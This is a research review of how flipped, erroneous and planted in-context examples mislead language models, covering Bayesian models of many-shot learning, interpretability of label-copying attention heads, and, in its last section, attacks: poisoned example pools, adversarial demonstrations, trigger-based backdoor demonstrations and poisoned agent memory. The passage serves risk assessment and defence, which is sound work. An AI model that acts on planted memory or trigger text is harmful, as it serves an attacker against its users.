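Another assumption, that the two rules disagree about every example, is often false. Suppose a prompt contains 400 labelled reviews, including eight complaints about delivery. Six of those complaints are wrongly labelled positive, and every other label is correct. The overall noise rate is 1.5%. But the narrow rule "complaints about delivery are positive" gives the same labels as the right rule for the other 392 reviews, so those reviews are no evidence against it. Among the eight complaints, the noise rate is 75%, and the wrong rule leads by four examples. If each example changes the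 odds by a factor of 1.2, that lead only about doubles the wrong rule's odds. If the factor is 9, the lead multiplies them by 6,561, enough to overturn a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it. A noise rate is therefore little help in judging a consistent error until someone has worked out which examples the two rules label differently.

The formula fails when examples are weighted unequally. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, with the correct ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two kinds alternating. If every example counted equally, the three prompts would produce the same predictions. For almost all the models and tasks tested, the predictions differed significantly and leaned toward whichever kind of label came last.

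A minority of wrong examples can outweigh the correct ones if the model weights examples unequally. If the wrong examples make up the last 30% of a prompt and each counts three times as much as an earlier one, their total weight is 0.9, against 0.7 for the correct examples. Wrong examples that resemble the question could also outweigh a correct majority if the model relies more on similar examples. The 50% threshold is therefore an upper limit under ideal conditions and a poor safety margin.

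### How well the account fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 0 to 128 examples in the prompt. Their five main datasets each held 1,000 yes-or-no questions with answers that fit a particular personality, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model seldom gives these answers by default, so the rule of answering as that personality would starts with a low prior. The researchers also ran a flipped-label test on sentences from financial news, permuting the labels positive, neutral and negative.

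As the number of examples grew, the probability of the answer that fit the personality followed the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Across the five datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. On the flipped-label task it was 0.96, although the model needed substantially more examples to adopt the flipped labels.

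These correlations are less direct evidence about prompt length than they seem, because they cover changes in activation steering as well as in the number of examples. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it toward or away from a behavior, and in the formula it adds a constant to the log odds. The held-out data differed from the rest in steering strength, not in the number of examples, so a good score doesn't show that someone could measure a model with 20 examples and predict its behavior with 500. The formula also describes averages over many randomly drawn prompts, so a particular prompt may switch earlier or later.

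The pattern held for other models. Correlations were 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The predicted and measured switch points also correlated, at 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.98, but this larger model was easier to influence and began to match the personalities after only a few examples.

Arora and colleagues tested prediction from short prompts to longer ones, though only on small models they trained from scratch on artificial data. They fitted four laws to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a modified power law.

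When Arora and colleagues fitted whole curves on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. The four laws' average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit about as well. For someone who builds prompts, the useful part of the account is the shape of the curve, in which consistent errors seem to do nothing for a long stretch and then cause a rapid change.

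### Flipped labels that models only partly adopt

Kossen and colleagues tested models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families on nine classification datasets, adding examples until the context window was full. Large models learned to predict flipped labels with accuracy well above chance, but their predictions then leveled off, leaving a persistent gap between flipped and ordinary labels. This contradicts the formula, which implies that enough flipped examples will eventually make a model about as certain of flipped labels as it is of correct ones.

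The gap was clearer in the probability of the expected label and in entropy than in accuracy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over several answers. With the longest prompts, LLaMa-2-70B had higher entropy for flipped labels than for ordinary ones on all nine datasets. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't remove the effect of preferences from training. When they replaced the labels with the letters A and B, for which the model had no preference, it learned them more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the flipped ones.

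The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Arora and colleagues' law, a permanent gap would appear as a lower ceiling, *P*⁺, for the flipped rule, meaning that the model had switched to that rule but applied it less reliably than the one it practiced in training. The studies also used different models. Kossen and colleagues tested earlier ones and excluded any fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common step in making a chat assistant. Training did not protect the model from flipped labels in either study, and a leveling-off in confidence would not help a builder much if the model's most likely answer were already wrong.

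Examples can also stop helping for reasons unrelated to flipped labels. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on 23 reasoning tasks with correct answers. With prompting alone, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model reached 57.1% accuracy when 30 examples were available and 56.6% with about 150. Over the same increase in data, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 69.7% with fine-tuning, and from 68.7% to 78.7% with fine-tuning on prompts that themselves contained examples. Some of the leveling-off in flipped-label experiments may reflect this general limit of prompting.

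One of their tasks also shows that a model can't always learn a consistent rule from examples in the prompt. The model read a string of 20 zeros and ones and had to state, digit by digit, whether the running count of ones was even or odd. Gemma-2 27B scored no more than about 2% with up to 300 examples in the prompt, although fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised its score to 100%. Consistent errors are dangerous when they follow a rule the model can easily learn, such as a swap of two categories. Consistent errors that follow an intricate rule may affect the model more like random noise.

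Telling the model about the flip helps, but how much depends on the method. Kossen and colleagues found that instructions describing the flipped labels improved predictions at first but stopped helping as the number of examples grew. When Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a navigation task with flipped answers, a sentence announcing the flip considerably raised accuracy on those answers, with or without examples in the prompt. Neither study tested whether telling the model to ignore wrong examples would keep its answers correct.

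### Model size and instruction tuning

In 2023, researchers thought that only large models could follow flipped labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023, usually cited as Wei and colleagues) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per category. They used six two-category datasets and kept the test answers correct, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%.

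Small models' scores barely changed when the labels were flipped. The largest GPT-3 model fell to about chance, but not clearly below it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every one of its original answers, so it had learned most of the flipped rule from 32 examples. The lowest score for PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters, was 31%.

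Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp division by size. In their tests, flipped labels also shifted small models' probabilities, and never fully overrode large models' training. Size seems to change how strongly a model responds, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's quick adoption of new personalities is consistent with this.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theoretical reason. They analyzed a simplified one-layer model that predicts a number from a list of input features, and measured its size by how many independent directions in the data it could use. The best small model uses only the directions along which the data vary most. A larger one also uses the minor directions, so it picks up more of the noise in the labels. They reached the same conclusion for a two-layer model on a classification problem.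 However, the noise in the one-layer analysis is random, so the argument better explains why larger models are sensitive to scattered errors than why they adopt a consistent rule.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, seemed to offer some protection. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM did no worse than guessing even when Lu and colleagues flipped every label, though the training also made them better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". But instruction tuning did not protect every model. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from a family trained to follow instructions, still adopted the flipped labels. So did the instruction-tuned Llama model in Bigelow and colleagues' test, given enough examples.

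Arora and colleagues' results suggest why such training may delay the switch without preventing it. Long runs of harmful examples can weaken the refusals a model learned in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers fitted their law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that post-training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. In the formula, *b* had become more negative, but each example still added evidence. This finding concerns behavior that the examples demonstrate, which is narrower than broad misalignment, where harmful or hostile answers spread to unrelated questions.

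That interpretation rests on one pair of models and on a law that fits no better than its rivals. Experiments on the small artificial-data models support it only in part. Modest amounts of ordinary fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior, though larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift it. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed what the models had learned about each task. Post-training can therefore do more than adjust the prior, but a builder shouldn't assume that a model that ignores ten flipped examples will ignore 500.

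### When every example has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, May 2026) reports a failure that occurs without flipped labels and fits the Bayesian account poorly. Liu gave six base models (models without post-training) eight examples that all had the same label, followed by a question whose answer was the other label. When the task was to sort descriptions into dogs and cats, accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The models had 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the largest showed the widest gap. Three of the models gave similar results on sentiment, temperature and size.

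A Bayesian learner could behave this way, since eight identical labels are good evidence that the task is to always answer "cat". To rule this out, Liu labeled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words. These follow no coherent rule, so a Bayesian learner should learn little from them and rely on what it already knows. But the four models in this test put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

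Liu also argues from evidence about the models' internal computations. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers represented the correct answer almost perfectly, and later layers then overwrote it. In Pythia-1B, Liu traced much of the failure to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Liu argues that no Bayesian process would work out the right answer and then discard it. But the laws of Bigelow and Arora describe what a model outputs, not how its layers compute it, and Liu does not dispute such descriptions. The nonsense-word result is harder to reconcile with those laws. A defender of the Bayesian account could say that "choose from the labels shown" is a task with a high prior, but the account predicts less if it can add a task for every new result.

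The experiments also show that equal weighting can fail badly. When seven examples had the other label, a single correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came directly before the question, but had no effect if it came first. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels agreed and 0% when all eight did.

Fixation is unlikely to arise by chance in a long prompt. With two equally common labels, eight random examples all share a label less than 1% of the time, and hundreds practically never do. Choosing examples by retrieval makes fixation more likely, because the examples most similar to a question often share a category. Each of those examples can still be correct. With four categories, leaving one out of the examples was enough to cut that category's probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, so a prompt with many categories that happens to omit one may also suppress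 it.

It is less clear how much of this applies to long prompts and deployed assistants. Liu tried 16 examples on only one small model. The failure persisted, but accuracy with balanced labels also fell. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when given the examples as plain text. Formatting the prompt as a chat reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels than with balanced ones. A low score for one category can therefore come from missing or unbalanced labels as well as from a wrong rule. Counting the labels in the prompt is a quick way to distinguish the two causes.

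## Tracing how the model copies wrong examples

One wrong example can change a model's answer even when several correct ones contradict it. To find out how, researchers have examined what happens inside a model as it processes the prompt and produces an answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so the experiments mostly use small models that anyone can download.

### One wrong example against seven correct ones

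*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks that models can't do without examples. In Operator Induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. Given 4 ? 3 = 7, 6 ? 5 = 11 and 2 ? 8 = 10, the question mark means addition, so the answer to 8 ? 5 is 13. In Fake Word Inference, the examples translate invented phrases, such as "zandolex vundelka" for "purple sheep", and the model has to name the color described by a new phrase that begins with "zandolex".

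Without examples, the four models were close to guessing on the first task and almost always wrong on the second. Eight clean examples made a large difference:

| Model | Operators, no examples | Operators, 8 clean examples | Fake words, no examples | Fake words, 8 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35% | 88% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 75% | 7% | 84% |
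| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 91% | 8% | 93% |

The researchers then gave one example the answer that a different rule would produce. In a prompt of additions, for instance, they might include 9 ? 1 = 8, which fits subtraction. They used prompts with four, six or eight examples and corrupted each position in turn. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Models still lost accuracy when seven of eight examples were correct.

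A prompt with one wrong example in eight has a noise rate of 12.5%, well below the 25% to 40% that models tolerated in some experiments on scattered errors. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since a model can't learn from training what an invented word means. The result also conflicts with the simplest Bayesian account, in which every example counts equally, so seven correct examples should easily outweigh one wrong one.

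When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer used that example's operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing between the two wrong operators at random would produce this match at most 50% of the time. These figures differ slightly from the adoption rate because they exclude questions that the model already got wrong with clean examples.

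The harm also depended on the corrupted example's position, even though the examples were independent and equally informative. It persisted even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and the Qwen3 models used their extended thinking mode. However, the models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and the scoring took the last number in a response if it found no clearly marked answer. If conflicting examples made a model reason for longer, some of the measured losses may come from unfinished answers.

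### Reading a model's layers

A language model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. At each token, every attention head in a layer assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The rest of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

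Researchers have two common ways to read these states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on the states from one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the examples shows addition. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there:

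probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*W* × LayerNorm(*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ is the state after layer *l*, LayerNorm rescales it, *W* converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, consider the logit lens more meaningful than a probe. A probe can often find the right answer in the model's internal state whether or not the model uses it. The logit lens finds an answer only if the state already holds it in a form that the output step can read. Neither method proves that the information affects the final answer, so researchers also switch off parts of the model and check whether the answer changes.

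### Where correct and wrong prompts diverge

The 2023 experiments used ordinary text classification on 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 examples with permuted labels, where every example from one category carries the label of another. This extends label flipping to any number of categories. They also tried random labels, and prompts in which half the labels were correct and half permuted. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 0.15 lower with random labels and 0.12 lower with half-correct labels.

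GPT-J was at least partly learning the permutation. On the datasets with more than two categories, it chose the permuted label increasingly often as examples were added, reaching twice the initial rate after 40 examples.

The logit lens showed that accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. At what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, the two diverged sharply, and from there accuracy improved with correct examples and declined with wrong ones. They call this decline overthinking. In GPT-J, the divergence happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

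An accuracy of 47.7% is still far below 65.5%, so the middle layers of GPT-J were often wrong too. The pattern also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried 15 formats with wrong examples on one set of movie reviews. Accuracy rose and then fell through the layers in ten of them but not in four others, and the last format worked badly even with correct examples. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when all the examples were correct, so a right answer that disappears in the later layers does not prove that the prompt contains errors.

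### Heads that copy false labels

Attention heads caused most of the damage from GPT-J's late layers. Switching off only the heads in those layers raised accuracy with permuted labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the layers did. Switching off the other parts of the layers raised it only to 38.0%. The same test on GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the study at 20 billion parameters, lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

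To identify the heads responsible, the researchers built on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which describes heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document has mentioned "Professor Okafor", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" the next time "Professor" appears. The paper argues that, beyond this literal copying, such heads play a major role in learning from examples generally.

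A false induction head does the same with a wrong label. Suppose that the examples label tomato and garlic as "sport" and the question is about a beet. The head gives most of its weight to the labels that follow the other vegetables, and so makes "sport" more likely. Halawi and colleagues searched for such heads with the score

score = *a*(same) − *a*(other) / (*c* − 1)

where *a*(same) is the head's total weight on the labels of examples from the question's true category, *a*(other) is its total weight on the labels of all other examples, and *c* is the number of categories. With three categories, a head that puts 60% of its weight on the first group and 20% on the second scores 0.5. A head that spreads its weight evenly over three equally common categories scores zero.

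They picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Then they switched those heads off and tested the model on the 14 real datasets.

| Labels in the examples | Accuracy gap in GPT-J with 40 examples | Average cut in the gap without the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 0.28 | 38.9% |
| Random | 0.15 | 31.5% |
| Half correct, half permuted | 0.12 | 15.1% |

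Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1 to 2 points. Switching off five random heads instead widened the average gap for random and half-correct labels, so the heads Halawi and colleagues selected clearly contributed to the copying. They don't account for all of it, because more than 60% of the gap remained even with permuted labels. Switching them off also helped least with half-correct prompts, which are the most like real prompts.

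### Two stages of a conflict

The 2026 study looked for similar heads in tasks where both the correct rule and the wrong one have to come from the prompt. Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operator at each layer. When one example was corrupted, the probes detected both the correct operator and the wrong one, most clearly in the early to middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no probability for either until the late layers, where both became more likely. In the latest layer of the main results, one corrupted example lowered the correct operator's average probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong one's from 0.00 to 0.22. The correct operator was still more likely on average, so the wrong answers presumably came from prompts where the wrong operator was more likely.

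These measurements used a prompt reworded to have the model name the operator instead of calculating with it. The probes were also trained on prompts in which as few as one example in four showed the operator. Their response to a corrupted example therefore shows that the model represented a second rule, but not how much weight it gave that rule.

Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two stages, conflict creation and conflict resolution, and that different heads matter in each. Vulnerability heads, which lie mostly in the early to middle layers, concentrate on particular positions in the prompt and react strongly when the example there is corrupted. The score for a head and a position is *A* × *S*, where *A* is the average weight that the head gives to that example's tokens and

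*S* = ‖*o*(corrupted) − *o*(clean)‖ / ‖*o*(clean)‖

is the relative change in the head's output *o*. Susceptible heads lie mostly in the late layers. Their score is the drop in the head's support for the correct operator over the wrong one when a single example is corrupted.

In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads but only 4 of their 20 most vulnerable ones, so the late stage may be more general than the early one. Switching off vulnerability heads also made the most susceptible heads respond less to the corruption, which suggests that the early stage feeds into the late one. It also reduced the variance in accuracy loss between positions by 12% to 23%.

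The table shows how much accuracy on the arithmetic task improved when the researchers switched off 5, 8 or 10 heads and the prompt contained a corrupted example. It gives the best of the three results for each model.

| Model | Best gain from vulnerability heads | Best gain from susceptible heads | Effect of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
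| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

Only 2 of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads reached the paper's headline gain of over 10%. The gains are also relative, so a 10% gain would take a model from 60% accuracy to 66%. Choosing random heads instead always lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that the selected heads have some causal role. Qwen3-4B gained less than 2%, even though it had the higher of the two reported adoption rates. Either it had little accuracy to recover, or other parts of the model played the same role as the selected heads.

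A corrupted example also made Qwen3-4B's token predictions slightly less certain during reasoning, raising average entropy per token from 0.095 to 0.116. The standard deviation under each condition was about 0.02, as large as the rise, so entropy would be a poor way to detect a wrong example in a single prompt.

### The same heads support useful learning

Removing heads might be a repair if a few of them copy wrong examples, but Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give a reason for caution. They showed models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six models they tested, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra one, and did so more reliably with more examples. The test answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models couldn't simply have copied it.

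A model can therefore copy a rule from the examples as well as a label. Searching the prompt for a wrong answer may not reveal its source, because the examples contain the same error with different numbers.

In Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to a small group of heads in the later layers. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Disabling six of these heads reduced that to 0% and returned the model to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy, which would fully correct its answers if the off-by-one sums were mistakes in a prompt.

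But the same six heads helped the model shift letters in a simple cipher and add numbers in base 8, where 13 + 35 = 50. Disabling them substantially lowered accuracy on both tasks. Ye and colleagues warn that removing either these heads or the false induction heads from the 2023 study could damage useful abilities. Off-by-one sums and base-8 sums both differ from ordinary arithmetic in a regular way, and only the prompt's author knows which is intended.

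The 2023 study found that removing attention heads did little harm, but the two results are compatible. GPT-J could already recognize positive reviews to some extent, so it didn't depend entirely on its ability to learn from examples. Losing part of that ability would do more harm on a cipher, or on any other task that people use many-shot prompts to teach, because the model has to learn those tasks from the examples.

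### A right answer that doesn't reach the output

The clearest case of a model representing the right answer and then giving the wrong one is still Liu's result for Llama-3.2-1B with identical labels. Accuracy measured with the logit lens fell from almost 100% at layer 11 to 0% by layer 14. But it also fell to 49% by the end of the network with balanced labels, so the late layers often lost the right answer even without a misleading pattern in the labels.

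Liu's tests also show why it may be hard to attribute the effect to a few heads. In Pythia-1B, copying the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels into a run with identical labels restored 88% of the correct answer's lost probability. But switching off the heads that pushed hardest toward the wrong label didn't help, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Liu suggests that other heads compensate when some are switched off. Copying in outputs from a better prompt is also impractical as a repair, because anyone who had that prompt could use it directly.

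Researchers disagree about how to interpret the right answer in the middle layers. Halawi and colleagues began with the conjecture that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one anyway. Ye and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the model works out the ordinary answer, then applies the change that the examples call for. The right answer would then be an intermediate result, like the ordinary sum before adding the extra one. Both accounts fit the measurements, and both predict that examples can mislead a model on questions it would answer correctly without them, so a good zero-shot score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist wrong examples.

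The two-step description fits the 2026 tasks less well, because the model had no ordinary answer to start from in them. Both rules came from the examples, and the model followed the wrong one even though the correct one had more support. This is the more worrying result for many-shot prompts that teach something new.

Jiao and colleagues used at most 8 examples and Halawi and colleagues at most 40, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to prompts with hundreds. Because a head's weights add up to 1, a head that spreads them widely gives each example less influence as the prompt grows, and one error among 500 might have little effect. But a head that picks out the examples most like the question could still put most of its weight on that error if it is the closest match.

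The effect of model size is just as uncertain. No model in these internal studies had more than 20 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2026 conflict study had 8 billion. Larger models might resolve conflicts better, but they also picked up flipped labels more readily in earlier tests. Most builders can't check this themselves, because they use commercial models over the internet and can't inspect the layers or switch off attention heads. They can still compare a model's answers with and without a wrong example, as Jiao and colleagues did before examining any model's internals.

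## Assessing planted and harmful examples

Tests with accidental errors are a poor guide to the damage planted examples can do. Accidental errors get into a prompt by chance or through someone's habits, whereas someone who plants an example can choose what it contains, which questions it resembles and how many copies to add. Several of the attacks researchers have tested even leave every label correct.

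### What an attacker can do

The risk depends on who can write to the example pool, how many entries they control, whether they can influence which entries the system retrieves, and what they want the model to do.

Published attacks assume very different levels of access. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can edit part of the pool but doesn't know which model will use it, how many examples each prompt will contain or what users will ask. A contributor to a public dataset would be in this position. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls the whole deployment, including the demonstrations, while users can only send questions. That fits a dishonest supplier or employee better than an outsider.

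The number of planted entries means little unless you also know how the system picks its examples. Suppose an attacker controls ten of the 10,000 entries in a pool, or 0.1%. If the system draws 500 entries at random for each prompt, about 40% of prompts will contain at least one planted example. If it instead retrieves the entries most similar to each question, ten entries that resemble questions about one product could appear in nearly every prompt about that product and in almost no others.

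Some attackers want the model to fail in general, which an ordinary accuracy test can detect. Others want one chosen output, such as approval for a particular applicant. This second kind of attack may change a single answer in thousands, and the attacker has a reason to keep the others correct so that nobody investigates.

### Why a noise test does not limit the risk

A noise test corrupts a random share of the examples and reports the average loss over all the test questions. A targeted attacker instead chooses which examples to alter and which question to target, to make the loss as large as possible. If the attacker can choose freely, this maximum is at least as large as the average. The noise test therefore gives a lower limit on the harm that the same number of planted examples could do, but a builder needs an upper limit. An attacker can also rewrite the inputs, which a test with random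 labels leaves unchanged.

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested two models that work on tables instead of text. They predict a row's missing label from the labeled rows in their context, with no training on that table. Alparslan used 30 datasets with two categories each, and each attack targeted a single prediction that the model had originally got right. One planted row with the wrong label reversed 53% of these predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three planted rows reversed almost all of them.

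The contexts held between 432 and 2,400 rows, so one planted row gave a noise rate of 0.04% to 0.23%. Performance on the other test rows hardly changed. When the planted row had the correct label instead, almost no predictions changed, so the wrong label caused the damage.

One of the two models, TabPFN, predicts by a weighted vote of the labels in the context. The planted row added its own vote and also shifted weight toward genuine rows with the wrong label. Counting the planted examples would not capture this second effect.

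Language models may resist the attack better on tasks they know from training. Alparslan also deliberately chose an easily detected attack, so the results show how much harm is possible if nobody checks the context, not how hard the attack would be to catch. Conventional models trained on the same data were often just as vulnerable, though the predictions of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, hardly changed. In-context learning makes the attack faster, because a planted row takes effect at the next prediction. The attacker can then delete the row, so someone who inspects the pool a week later may find nothing wrong.

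### Attacks on older models

Direct evidence on planted text examples comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and from short prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed the wording of demonstrations but not their labels or the test question. They counted how often a right answer became wrong. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B.

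| Dataset and task | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, topics | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| TREC, types of question | 42.0% | 78.4% | 90.8% |
| RTE, whether one text follows from another | 77.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The attack also succeeded more often with more demonstrations on the other two models, GPT2-XL and Vicuna-7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that additional demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. But the attacker could alter every demonstration, so a prompt with eight demonstrations also gave the attacker eight places to make changes. The experiment shows that an attacker who controls more examples does more damage, but it can't show whether one planted example is more dangerous in a long prompt than in a short one. That question is more useful to someone building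 a many-shot prompt from a mostly trustworthy pool.

The attacker in the main experiment could also see the test question and the probabilities the model gave to each label. Few real attackers would know that much. When Wang and colleagues prepared the demonstrations without seeing the question, the attack still succeeded up to 72.3% of the time on DBpedia.

A year later, He and colleagues tested their less informed attacker on GPT-4. They used a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, to alter examples in three ways, changing only the inputs and keeping the correct labels. They then put five altered examples in each prompt. For comparison, they tried unaltered inputs with random labels.

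| Dataset and task | Clean accuracy | With random labels | With altered examples, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English | 85.8% | 82.1% | 69.6% to 75.8% |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% to 86.1% |
| Emo, emotion in messages | 84.9% | 81.7% | 78.1% to 80.9% |
| Poem Sentiment, sentiment of verses | 72.4% | 63.8% | 56.7% to 60.9% |
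| AG News, news topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.1% to 84.7% |

He et al. summarize the loss as about 10%, which matches the average of 10.3 points, but individual losses ranged from 4.0 to 16.2. Random labels caused an average loss of 4.2 points. A builder who estimated the risk from random labels would have expected less than half the actual average loss, even though the random-label prompts contained wrong answers and the altered prompts contained none.

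In this test, the attacker had altered the entire pool. In another, using Llama-2-7B and the film reviews, He and colleagues altered only part of it. Accuracy fell by just over 7 points with 10% of the pool altered and by 15 points with 20%. Giving every example a random label had lowered the same model's accuracy on this dataset by 6.5 points, so altering a tenth of the pool did about as much harm as randomizing all the labels.

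The average understates the drop in accuracy on the affected prompts. With 10% of the pool altered, only about 41% of five-example prompts would contain an altered example. If the other prompts kept their normal accuracy, the affected ones lost about 17 points. The comparison with random labels may not hold for other tasks, because Llama-2-7B lost 29.5 points on the emotion dataset from random labels alone. The study also didn't include prompts with more than seven examples, so it provides little evidence on whether hundreds of clean examples would dilute the effect of the altered ones.

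### Planted examples with correct labels

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack to produce a chosen output rather than general failure. The demonstrations had correct labels but taught the model to link a signal in the prompt with one category. When the signal appeared, the model tended to output that category regardless of the right answer. On OPT models, the attack succeeded an average of 95.0% of the time across three classification datasets.

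Models mostly answered normally when the attacker's signal was absent. In one test on film reviews, OPT-13B gave the attacker's category every time the signal was present, while its accuracy on normal questions fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%. Some smaller models lost more accuracy. For example, GPT-Neo 2.7B fell from 69.5% to 61.7% on news topics in one version of the attack.

A label check would find no wrong labels in these prompts, and accuracy would often drop too little from the clean prompt's level to attract attention. To detect the attack, the tester would have to include the attacker's signal in the test questions without knowing what it was. Qiu and colleagues had already shown with edited film reviews that correct examples can lower accuracy by accident, but here the attacker designs correct examples to do harm, and measured accuracy barely changes.

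These models are now several generations old, and the attacker controlled the whole prompt. An attacker who planted a few entries in a large pool would have less control, especially if the system draws examples at random. But the study still shows that correct labels don't prove a pool is safe.

### Poisoned agent memory

An attacker may need no direct access to an agent's memory, because text the agent meets on a web page or in a tool's output can find its way there. For the attack to work, the agent has to store the text, retrieve it later and act on it:

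chance of success = chance of storage × chance of retrieval once stored × chance of acting on it once retrieved

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the storage of malicious text and its later retrieval as separate steps. Earlier security benchmarks for agents tested only whether malicious text took effect within the same session, so they couldn't detect an attack that is stored in memory and takes effect in a later session.

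An agent that retrieves planted text doesn't always act on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gave the same planted text to agents running on different models. With the Letta memory system, the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the text 100% of the time but did what the attacker wanted in only 15.1% of cases. The agent on GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it 72.2% of the time but did what the attacker wanted in 46.3% of cases. With Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini retrieved the text on 38.1% of later tasks and acted on it in just 0.3%. A builder who measured only retrieval would therefore wrongly conclude that the GLM-5.3-Flash agent was the more vulnerable of the two Letta agents.

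*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that examines how an agent's memory forms. The agent turns records of past tasks into stored guidance, which it reads before making new decisions. The researchers interfered with this process in five ways and tested six models released in 2026. They counted an attack as successful if the agent switched to the attacker's preferred behavior on a question it had handled as intended both with no memory and with clean memory. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models.

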